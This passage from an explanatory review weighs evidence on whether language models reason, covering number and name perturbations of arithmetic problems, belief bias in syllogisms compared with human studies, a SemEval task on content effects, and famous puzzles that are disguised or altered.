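A separate problem is that the permitted ranges can make the arithmetic harder. The toy template required a total between 100 and 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it could not generate the original question, which had 62 toys and 14 balls. A child who understood both versions perfectly would still make more mistakes on 238 − 148 than on 62 − 48.

Ivanova and colleagues argue that solving a word problem has two parts, turning the text into operations and carrying them out, and that only the first is reasoning. To see how much the second part might matter, they gave two small models plain addition problems and used the results to estimate the chance of getting all three sums in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's number ranges and 86.6% with ranges that fit the original question. That 4.5-point difference is close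 to the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimates for both models come from one template, which may not be typical.

Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their number ranges. They concede that the new versions have more three-digit answers but show that models of this size can handle such numbers. They checked every equation Gemma 2 9B wrote while solving the problems and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with three equations, that difference would lower accuracy by less than two points, but the model lost almost eight, so arithmetic errors alone can't explain most of the drop. They might explain most of it for Phi-3.5-mini, whose plain addition is less reliable.

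### Comparing each question with its own versions

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original models, all publicly downloadable, and left out the four from OpenAI. Because they ran the models themselves, they had each model's answer to every question, whereas Ivanova and colleagues had only the published averages.

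The 5,000 new questions are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, since each template supplies 50 of them. If a model can't handle discounts, one discount template may produce 50 wrong answers with a single cause. McNemar's test, which Jiang and colleagues used on the Linda problems, is for single matched pairs, and here each original question has 50 partners. Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression instead:

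log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *variant* + *u*

Here *p* is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. *Variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The random intercept *u* has one value for each template, shared by all 51 of its questions, and accounts for how hard that template is for the model. The coefficient *b* therefore measures the typical difference between an original question and its own new versions.

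The result is easier to read as an odds ratio, *e* to the power *b*, where 1 means no difference. Phi-2's ratio was 0.23. If Phi-2 had an 80% chance of answering an original question correctly, its odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives odds of 0.92 to 1, or about a 48% chance of answering a new version correctly.

Długosz and colleagues tested how much each estimate depended on the choice of questions. They fitted the regression to 2,000 random samples, each made by drawing 100 templates from the original 100 with repeats allowed. The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models, but only for Phi-2 after a correction for testing 20 models at once.

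Scores on the new versions fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of about five points across all 20. With only 100 original questions, a five-point drop in a single model will usually not be statistically significant even if it is real, so a non-significant result does not show that a model did just as well. The agreement between models also suggests a real drop, although they all answered the same questions and many are related. A shared cause seems likely, and either memorisation of the original questions or larger numbers in the new versions could explain it.

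The rerun also supports the suspicion about duplicated rows. Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the new versions, so the largest drop in the 2024 paper shrank to 0.3 percentage points. Llama 3 8B scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, whereas before it had scored higher.

### Number size and other prompts

Długosz and colleagues compared the distributions of whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions. They found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12, meaning that the share of numbers below any given size differs by at most 12 percentage points between the sets. Where the gap is largest, the share is lower in the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

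To test whether this mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a load, found by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy question has a load of about 5.1 and Valeria's version about 7.4. They then added the load to the regression for each of the eight models with a significant drop:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *variant* + *c* × *load* + *u*

*b* now compares original and new questions as if their numbers were equally large. They also repeated the test with four other prompts, which kept the eight solved examples but presented the solutions differently. Two used ordinary language, one with brief steps and the other with headings for what is given and what to find. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that the program did the arithmetic instead of the model.

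| Model | Original → new versions (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, number size held equal | Other prompts with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Both in ordinary language |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 → 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | One in code |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 → 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | One in ordinary language |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 → 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | None |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 → 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | None |
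| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | None |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 → 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | None |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 → 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | None |

With number size held equal, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct). This doesn't mean the drop disappeared. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved about halfway back to 1 on the logarithmic scale, so larger numbers may well explain half of its drop. Gemma 2B's odds ratio moved less than a fifth of the way, and its drop lost significance mainly because it was close to the significance threshold to begin with. For Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral and Llama 3 8B, number size explains essentially none of the drop.

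Phi-2 is the clearest case of a model struggling with arithmetic. When it wrote programs instead of doing the sums itself, its score on the new versions rose from 39.7% to around 65%, and the gap between original and new questions was no longer significant. Długosz and colleagues infer that its reasoning was largely intact, but this is probably too generous. When asked about a car rental from 3 PM to 9 PM, Phi-2 kept doubling the hourly price past the fortieth hour.

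A single answer can also contain both kinds of failure. On the problem about Valeria's toys, Mistral 7B Instruct added the right three numbers but got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got a negative number of balls, and replied that the problem must contain an error.

Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral fit the original paper's explanation best. Their scores fell seven or eight points on the new versions with the standard prompt, but much less with most other prompts, and the size of the numbers did not matter. With headings in the solved examples, Gemma 2 9B scored 72.0% on the original questions and 71.2% on the new versions. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two models' results except patterns learned in training. If so, the prompt's familiar wording helped the models with familiar questions, and with a different prompt they could solve the new versions about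 as well as the originals.

The vanishing drops should be read with some caution, though. The eight models were chosen for this part of the study because they had shown unusually large drops. Some of those drops were probably partly luck, so a second test would likely show smaller ones even if the prompt made no difference. Llama 3 8B's result is even weaker evidence. Under the two new prompts in ordinary language, it often wrote nothing, and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% or lower. It showed little drop between the two sets of questions because it did about equally badly on both.

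All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-4o's accuracy had not dropped when the names and numbers were changed, so there was nothing to explain for that model.

### Five small kiwis

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on problems with added clauses that were meant to be irrelevant, so this drop can't be dismissed on statistical grounds. However, the clauses may not have been irrelevant.

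In one question, Liam buys school supplies and has to work out what to pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291. The reasoning model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is simply wrong because it is what Liam would have paid last year. Another question gives the price of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Donating bread doesn't change what it cost, so the answer is $60. But the word "if" seems to make the donation relevant, so a model that answers $39, the difference for the food that is left, has made a fairly sensible guess about an odd question.

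Hertwig and Gigerenzer made a similar point about the Linda problem, in which people assume that Linda's description matters because somebody included it. School arithmetic strengthens the assumption that included information matters, since nearly every number in a textbook problem is used in the solution.

A replication in March 2026 tested this, and Benjamin Sturgeon published its questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 questions from the Apple templates, following the published examples, and 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered the questions. The replication found a drop close in size to the original.

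Next, GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or in fact relevant. It judged only 117 of the 945 truly irrelevant. On questions with those clauses, the three models scored 0 to 2 points lower than on the same kind of question without a clause, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when the 2024 paper came out, so its recovery must be due to the choice of questions rather than newer training.

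Some of the rejected clauses were plainly relevant. One reduced the value of three of a player's baskets from three points to two, which changes his total. One of the accepted clauses added a 15% discount for buying 50 or more anchors to a question about buying fewer. That clause could still mislead models, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that models commonly turned mentions of a discount into multiplication, whatever the context.

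The filter is the weak point because GPT-5.5 may tend to misread the same clauses as the other models. If so, it would call those clauses ambiguous and remove exactly the questions that expose the fault. It might remove the kiwi question, for example, although few people would defend the answer 185. Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as an auditor, and the two models often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One auditor kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. With either auditor's selection, though, the drop was indistinguishable from zero, so the result doesn't depend on using the stricter one.

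With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the replication also has a margin of error of about four points either way. It can't rule out a small remaining weakness, but it does rule out a drop of around 30 points on the clauses that passed. People who had not seen any model's answers would have been better judges of which clauses a careful reader should ignore.

### Names, numbers and clauses

The effect of changing only the names in a problem is weak evidence against reasoning. New names changed some answers in small models but barely changed the average score. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports similarly modest effects from rewording mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 96.1% to 96.4% and Qwen3-32B from 89.2% to 84.8%. Most of the changes were decreases, but few exceeded five points.

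New numbers seem to lower small models' scores by roughly five points. The Apple templates can't show how much of this drop comes from models memorising the original questions, because the templates also changed the size of the numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) avoids that problem by changing the people, objects and relationships in a question while keeping the calculations and the answer. It tested 14 recent leading models and found consistent drops, so larger numbers can't be the only reason that reworded arithmetic is harder. But changing a relationship alters a question much more than changing a name does, and the rewritten questions are only approximately as difficult as the originals.

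The irrelevant clauses had by far the largest effect, and the explanation may differ between models. For GPT-4o, unclear questions seem to account for most of the effect. For the smallest models, there is evidence against this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and a small Phi-3 model eight solved examples, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. If the models had merely misjudged what the questioner wanted, the examples should have improved their scores. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

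## Syllogisms with believable, absurd and nonsense content

Changing the names hardly affected the arithmetic scores, perhaps because nobody has prior beliefs about details such as how many toys Valeria owns. Other changes of wording turn a sensible statement into a false one without changing the logic. Psychologists have studied how such changes affect people since at least the 1920s, so the models' results can be compared with human results.

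A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are, whether or not the premises are actually true. For example, "all birds have feathers and robins are birds, so robins have feathers" is valid and has a believable conclusion. The same form can lead to an absurd conclusion, as in "all mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk." This argument is equally valid, but its first premise is false. The form also works with invented words, as in "all blargs are zimons and glorps are blargs, so glorps are zimons." Nobody has beliefs about glorps, so the form is the only basis for judging this argument.

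An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. All flowers need water and roses need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are flowers. By the same form, mice would be insects, because all insects need oxygen and so do mice. This gives four kinds of argument:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Robins have feathers | Whales walk |
| Invalid | Roses are flowers | Mice are insects |

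Logic and belief agree about the robins and the mice, and they conflict about the whales and the roses. The content effect is the influence of believability on judgements of validity. A simple measure of this effect is a person's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus their accuracy when the two conflict. A score of zero can mean that the person judged only the form or that they tossed a coin.

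### How people judge syllogisms

The standard experiment comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Students at Plymouth Polytechnic read short passages on topics such as smoking or police dogs, each containing two premises. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This conclusion is valid but hard to believe. It is true that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the same premises, because they allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

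These are the percentages of conclusions that the students accepted:

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, the students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted, a content effect of 65 percentage points. In the other two experiments, the effect was roughly 39 and 50 points.

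The students might have reasoned correctly from premises they had misread. Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980), in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, had explained 80% of people's decisions as sound rules applied to a personal reading of the premises. People often misread "all A are B" to mean that all B are A as well. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises with "no" and "some", which mean the same in either order. They also gave the premises without the passage and, in the third experiment, told students to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed. The content effect still appeared under all these conditions.

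Some of the students thought aloud. In about a quarter of cases they worked from the premises to the conclusion, and belief then influenced them less but still had an effect. In these cases they rejected 30% of the valid but unbelievable conclusions, compared with 70% when students mentioned only the conclusion, and they accepted 54% of the invalid but believable ones.

Belief might make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it might only make them readier to say "valid". Acceptance rates alone can't show which is true. Suppose a person says "valid" when their impression of an argument's validity passes some threshold, and that impression is on average one standard deviation stronger for valid arguments. With a strict threshold, the person might accept 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones, and with a lenient threshold, 98% and 84%. The difference falls from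 34 points to 14, although the person's ability to tell the arguments apart hasn't changed.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, fitted a model of this kind to 22 studies with 993 participants, who had rated their confidence in each answer. Overall, believability changed how readily people said "valid" but not how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, although the pattern seemed to vary with how well people reasoned. People can therefore show a large content effect even when their ability to follow the logic is intact.

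### The same problems for people and models

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and five models the same new problems. The models, all now long out of date, were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2. In the main experiment, 625 people each answered three questions, one from each of three tasks.

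In the easiest task, people and models had to choose the right ending to a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The correct option of the two is that seas are smaller than puddles, which contradicts common sense. Both groups mostly chose correctly, and content had no significant effect on accuracy.

The syllogisms were harder. Of the 96 problems, 48 had conclusions that fit ordinary beliefs and 48 had conclusions that contradicted them, and half of each set were valid. People and all five models were significantly more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity. As in the 1983 experiments, the main error was accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow. The models also tended to fail on the same individual problems as people.

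In the third task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

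Lampinen and colleagues repeated this task with another 360 people and offered a bonus for the right answer, but the bonus made no significant difference. People did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The larger models generally did better than people, and realistic rules helped them too, though the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the five.

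Models that had seemed similar performed differently on the nonsense syllogisms. The PaLM models still told valid from invalid arguments fairly well. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla answered "valid" to nearly everything, so removing the familiar content exposed a default answer rather than a hidden ability to reason. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model had also judged the ordinary syllogisms by their content, regardless of their logic. In the card task, the nonsense version was a weaker control because its rules, such as "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", required simpler inferences than the other rules.

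More guidance often weakened the content effect. One strong model showed a large content effect in the card task, but when prompted for a chain of thought, it was fairly accurate with arbitrary and nonsense rules. The 2022 preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that Chinchilla went from heavily biased to almost perfect on the easiest task when given a few solved examples. This is consistent with the model having a method that it did not always use, as with GPT-4o and the hint about the conjunction fallacy. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2024) also compared people and models, and later papers cite both studies as evidence that models share human biases.

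### Newer models and invented words

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 more recent models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with invented words, one with the premises swapped and one with both changes. On average, the models scored 10.8 points higher where logic and belief agreed. Four of the six best models had gaps below two points.

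The average is hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Under this coding, 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a "belief bias" of 52 points.

The published figures allow an estimate of how much of each gap comes from this. The last column below gives the gap each model would have if believability had no effect and its accuracy on valid arguments and on invalid arguments stayed the same.

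| Model | Agree (%) | Conflict (%) | Gap | Gap expected without any effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | +0.9 | about +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 | about +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | +28.0 | about +30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | +46.9 | about +43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | about −25 |

The Qwen model answered "incorrect" to most valid arguments, believable or not, so its gap seems unrelated to belief. Most of the gap for Llama 3.2 3B, the largest in the study, comes from the same tendency to answer "incorrect". Gemma preferred the answer "correct", and its negative gap probably hides a content effect of about 11 points in the usual direction.

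Llama 3.2 3B also gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 92% of the time, but it recognised only 16% of valid arguments, so its consistency could come from answering "invalid" to most problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistent 99% of the time and answered 99.6% of all the problems correctly, which it couldn't have done by giving the same answer to every problem.

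*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) provides a cleaner nonsense control. A program generated arguments and wrote each in both plain English and words from Lewis Carroll, so that "A human chased a donkey that chased it" became "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". The models had to pick which of six conclusions must follow from the premises. They averaged 83.0% on 300 problems in English and 84.4% on the 300 in nonsense. Across all the comparisons between the two languages, the largest difference for any model was 6.7 points.

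So these models did not need familiar nouns and verbs to judge validity. But people have no firm beliefs about which donkey chased which, so the experiment doesn't show how the models handle valid arguments with absurd conclusions. Rabern and colleagues also asked the models to describe a small imaginary world in which an invalid argument has true premises and a false conclusion. GPT-4o did this correctly for only 10.0% of the arguments, although it scored 86.3% on validity. The reasoning model o3 scored almost 99% on both. GPT-4o must usually have judged validity without finding a counterexample it could write down.

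### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a task on the content effect. Teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The argument is invalid because the conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from the premises.

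The organisers measured the content effect as an average of four gaps in accuracy, ignoring their direction. Two of the gaps compare plausible with implausible arguments, once among the valid arguments and once among the invalid ones. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, once among the plausible and once among the implausible. The final score was

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

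A system that is right on 90.63% of the arguments and has a content effect of 7.47 scores 28.9, because its accuracy is divided by 1 + ln 8.47, or about 3.14. A system with the same accuracy but a content effect of 2.99 has a divisor of about 2.38 and scores 38.0. By the same formula, the students in the first Plymouth experiment would have scored between 11 and 12.

Two of the four gaps in this measure reflect a preference for one answer, whatever the content. A program that always answered "valid" would be right on all the valid arguments and none of the invalid ones. Its gaps would be 0, 0, 100 and 100, giving it a "content effect" of 50 even though it ignores content.

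Random mistakes also count as a content effect. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what to expect from a system that is equally accurate on all four kinds of argument. With accuracy *a* (as a fraction) and *N* arguments of each kind, the measured content effect will average about

200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

The English test had 191 arguments, about 48 of each kind. At 90.63% accuracy, chance alone produces an average content effect of about 4.7. The values 2.99 and 7.47 lie on either side of this average, so the nine-point difference between the two scores could well be due to chance. The score is even more erratic near the top, where a single mistake would reduce a perfect 100 to about 58. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions had a content effect significantly different from that of an unbiased system.

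Some of the wording was also ambiguous. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean either that no flower is a plant or that not every flower is. The official answers were based on the first reading, while their system used the second.

Many of the best results are weak evidence about language models because ordinary software did the logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 in English by extracting the form of each syllogism and looking it up in a list of the 24 valid forms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) combined five language-model classifiers with a logic solver.

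Kartáč and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3 4B, translate each sentence into a logical formula and a theorem prover judge the argument. On 500 training examples, this raised accuracy from 84.2% to 95.8% and cut the content effect from 14.7 to 2.3. When the model judged the formulas itself, accuracy was 79.2% and the content effect was 20.2. The formulas still used words such as "computer" as labels, which revealed the argument's subject. Content evidently affected the model's judgement more than its translation.

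A model can also learn to ignore content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms that used abstract placeholders instead of real things. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, which is lower than the roughly 3 that an unbiased system with the same accuracy would show by chance.

### Does a content effect count against reasoning?

Content effects don't seem to prove that a model fails to reason, because people, including the students in Plymouth, reason and also show these effects.

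Someone who takes invariance as the standard can accept the human results. Validity depends on form, so a person who accepts the argument about robins and rejects the one of the same form about whales was not judging validity alone. The students often judged the conclusion first and found reasons afterwards. On this view, the results show that people reason less often than they suppose. They don't excuse the models, because a proof checker that passed bad proofs of true theorems would be useless even if people made the same mistakes.

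However, if reasoning required complete invariance, nearly everyone would fail the test. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the card problems with arbitrary rules, yet it would be odd to conclude that mathematicians can't reason.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that abstract reasoning may be "a graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both people and models, with belief and logical form both contributing to the answer. Using belief this way can make sense when a person's logic is unreliable. Suppose that three out of four everyday arguments with believable conclusions are valid, and that a person judges validity from form correctly 70% of the time. If the person judges such an argument invalid, the odds that it is valid are 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, so "valid" is still the better guess. If the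 person's judgment is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to about 0.16 to 1, and the person should trust it.

A reasoner like this would show large content effects on hard problems and small ones on easy problems, which is roughly what the experiments found. This is only weak support, because anyone who gets nearly all the easy problems right has little room to show a content effect on them. Reasoning this way also wouldn't make the students' answers correct, because the experimenters had balanced the problems so that believability was no guide to validity, and had told the students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

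The better test holds believability fixed and compares valid arguments with invalid ones. In the second Plymouth experiment, students accepted 86% of valid and 66% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 62% and 13% of those with unbelievable conclusions. Validity raised acceptance by 20 points when the conclusion was believable and by 49 when it was not. The students were therefore reasoning to some extent, in the sense that their answers depended partly on form. Most of the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested also passed this test. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model did badly because they answered according to content, regardless of the logic.

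A close match between a model's errors and people's can't show that the model reasons. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the match. Models may copy mistaken inferences from human writing, or they may come to favour believable conclusions because most of what people write is believable. Neither explanation requires the model to reason, and behaviour alone is unlikely to show which is right. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi examined models' internal representations and found that validity and plausibility were represented in closely similar ways.

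Ordinary syllogisms are now too easy to show whether believable content affects the strongest models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash made so few mistakes that there was almost no room for an effect to show. Detecting any such effect would require arguments hard enough that the model sometimes gets them wrong.

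## Famous puzzles in disguise and with changed answers

A remembered solution can affect a model's answer much as a believable conclusion can. Famous puzzles are useful for testing this because they appear all over the internet with their solutions. Researchers change them in two ways. A disguised puzzle tells the old problem in new words but keeps its structure and answer. An altered puzzle keeps most of the old words but changes a detail so that the answer is different, as in the version of the horses puzzle with thirty-six animals.

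A model that only recalls solutions should fail both on famous puzzles in disguise and on those altered to have a different answer. It has to guess on a disguised puzzle because it won't recognise it, but it will recognise an altered puzzle and should give the original answer. Other causes of mistakes, such as hard arithmetic, long sentences and random slips, give no reason to expect the original answer in particular.

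### The zebra puzzle without the zebra

In the zebra puzzle, five houses stand in a row. Each is a different colour, and the residents differ in nationality, pet, favourite drink and brand of cigarettes. The clues are just enough to work out who lives where and who owns the zebra. For example, one clue puts the Norwegian in the first house and another puts him next to the blue house, so the blue house is second. The "Einstein" puzzle is very similar, with 15 clues and a fish in place of the zebra.

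Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, disguised both puzzles in stages. They first reduced each clue to a formula and rewrote it in a fixed style, for example "The person who likes green is the person drinking coffee". This rephrased version kept all the familiar items. Next, they replaced one to five of the categories. In one version with all five replaced, the Norwegian became a fan of folk music, the milk a Gothic Revival house, the blue house a motorbike and the horse a birthday in July. A separate version kept the categories and changed only the items. The Norwegian became Dutch, and the milk became Mirinda, a soft drink. There were three versions of each kind.

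The models had to fill in a grid of 25 cells, and their score was the share of cells they got right. Placing the items at random within the correct rows gives 20% on average. On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect. Their scores fell as more categories were replaced, and were close to 20% once all five were new. They did just as badly when the categories stayed the same and only the items changed. The scores of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 held up with two new categories but fell with more. Scores on the zebra puzzle were lower to begin with, and with more than two new categories only R1 did significantly better than chance.

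The stilted phrasing doesn't explain the drop, because the rephrased version has the same phrasing and most models did better on it than on the original zebra puzzle. Beyer and Reed also gave the publicly downloadable models thousands of newly generated puzzles. On new puzzles with a grid of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B filled in about 34% of the cells correctly, and these models generally did about as well on the disguised puzzles as on new ones. So the disguise seems to have removed the advantage of familiarity, which had hidden how bad the models were at ordinary puzzles.

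R1's mistakes also suggest recall. In the partly disguised puzzles, it filled in the undisguised rows perfectly and made mistakes only in the disguised ones. The rows of such a puzzle depend on each other, so a solver who gets the drinks wrong will usually get the nationalities wrong too. Getting some rows perfect and others wrong looks more like remembering part of the grid than working it out.

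However, one of the clues is ambiguous. It puts the green house "on the left of" the white house, which Beyer and Reed take to mean directly to the left. In a sample of wrong answers, they found that the GPT models often took such clues to mean "somewhere to the left". On that reading, the Einstein puzzle has seven solutions. The six extra ones agree with the official grid in only 3 to 11 of the 25 cells, so a model could reason perfectly and score as little as 12%. The original puzzle has the same ambiguity, but it doesn't affect a model that remembers the official solution.

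This probably explains only a minority of the failures. In 78% of the wrong answers sampled from the GPT models, the steps sounded like reasoning but made no sense, and some grids contained the same item twice. The models could usually place an item when a clue stated its position, even when the puzzle was fully disguised, but they did much worse on items that needed several deductions.

### Disguises that add work

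In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5. They rewrote problems from aptitude-test websites and a logic dataset into 1,108 questions that they describe as logically equivalent to the originals. On average, scores fell by 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 25% would count as 50%.

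The examples below show what kind of rewriting this was. The scores are GPT-5's, without any solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | Original | Rewritten | GPT-5's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Humans are mammals | It is false that, if something is not an animal, some human is not a mammal | 98 → 56 |
| Family relations | A is B's brother | A is the husband of B's sister-in-law | 52 → 46 |
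| Number series | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 77 → 60 |
| Directions | 5 km north, then 3 km east | Six stretches in four directions, ending at the same place | 64 → 44 |

Most of these rewrites hide familiar words but also make the problems harder. The walk has six stretches to keep track of instead of two. In the hardest number series, each number became a hash, a random-looking string of 32 characters that nobody can turn back into a number by hand. Even a sound but fallible reasoner would make more mistakes on these versions.

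Some of the rewrites also change the meaning. The husband of B's sister-in-law isn't necessarily B's brother, because the sister-in-law may be B's wife's sister. B's brother may also be unmarried. The logic example changes the meaning more subtly. In standard logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The rewritten sentence therefore keeps the original claim that every human is a mammal but adds the claim that something is not an animal.

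Borah and colleagues respond to the objection that the rewritten questions are harder by testing two human evaluators, who averaged up to 99% on both the original and the rewritten questions. This is good evidence that the questions can be answered. But the evaluators must have had a lookup table or a computer for the hashes, and high scores from two people with plenty of time don't show that the two sets are equally hard.

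GPT-5's low scores on the original questions are also suspicious. It got only 52% of the family puzzles right, but 73% after seeing a few solved examples. The scoring ignored capitals, punctuation and spacing but otherwise required an exact match with the official answer, so some of the failures without examples were probably correct answers in the wrong form. In one number series, GPT-5 decoded the hashes, found the rule and worked out that the missing number between 15 and 56 was 31. It then answered 141, the number that would come after the end of the series.

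A fairer control would have been new problems with as many steps as the rewritten ones, like the new grid puzzles in the zebra experiment. Without them, GPT-5's drop shows that convoluted wording causes errors, but gives little evidence about whether the model had relied on familiar wording before.

### The golden sheep

Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, each with and without a chain of thought, and asked every question four times. The models were nearly perfect on the classic versions of every probability puzzle except Simpson's paradox. Disguising the puzzles lowered scores by more than 20%, mostly because of models that answered without a chain of thought.

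The comparison uses few puzzles, since the whole set of counterintuitive problems has only 20 and not all of them have a famous original. Stronger models sometimes recognised a disguised puzzle and named the original, so the measured drop may understate how much those models depend on recognising a puzzle.

One of the puzzles is based on the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. The contestant should switch, because the first pick is right only one time in three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door.

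The new version replaces the goats with two sheep, one of which belongs to a billionaire who would pay a fortune to get it back. We want this "golden sheep", not the car. We can tell the two sheep apart, but the host can't. We choose a door, and the host opens one of the other doors, picked at random from those that hide a sheep. We see the ordinary sheep behind it. Should we switch?

Before the host does anything, our door is equally likely to hide any of the three prizes:

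| Behind our door | Chance | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1, because the other doors hide it and the car | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2, because the host picks between two sheep | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0, because it is behind our own door | 0 |

The host shows the ordinary sheep with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. In two thirds of those cases (1/3 out of 1/2), the golden sheep is behind our door, so we should not switch. Switching would still win the car two times in three, as in the original puzzle, but in this version we don't want the car.

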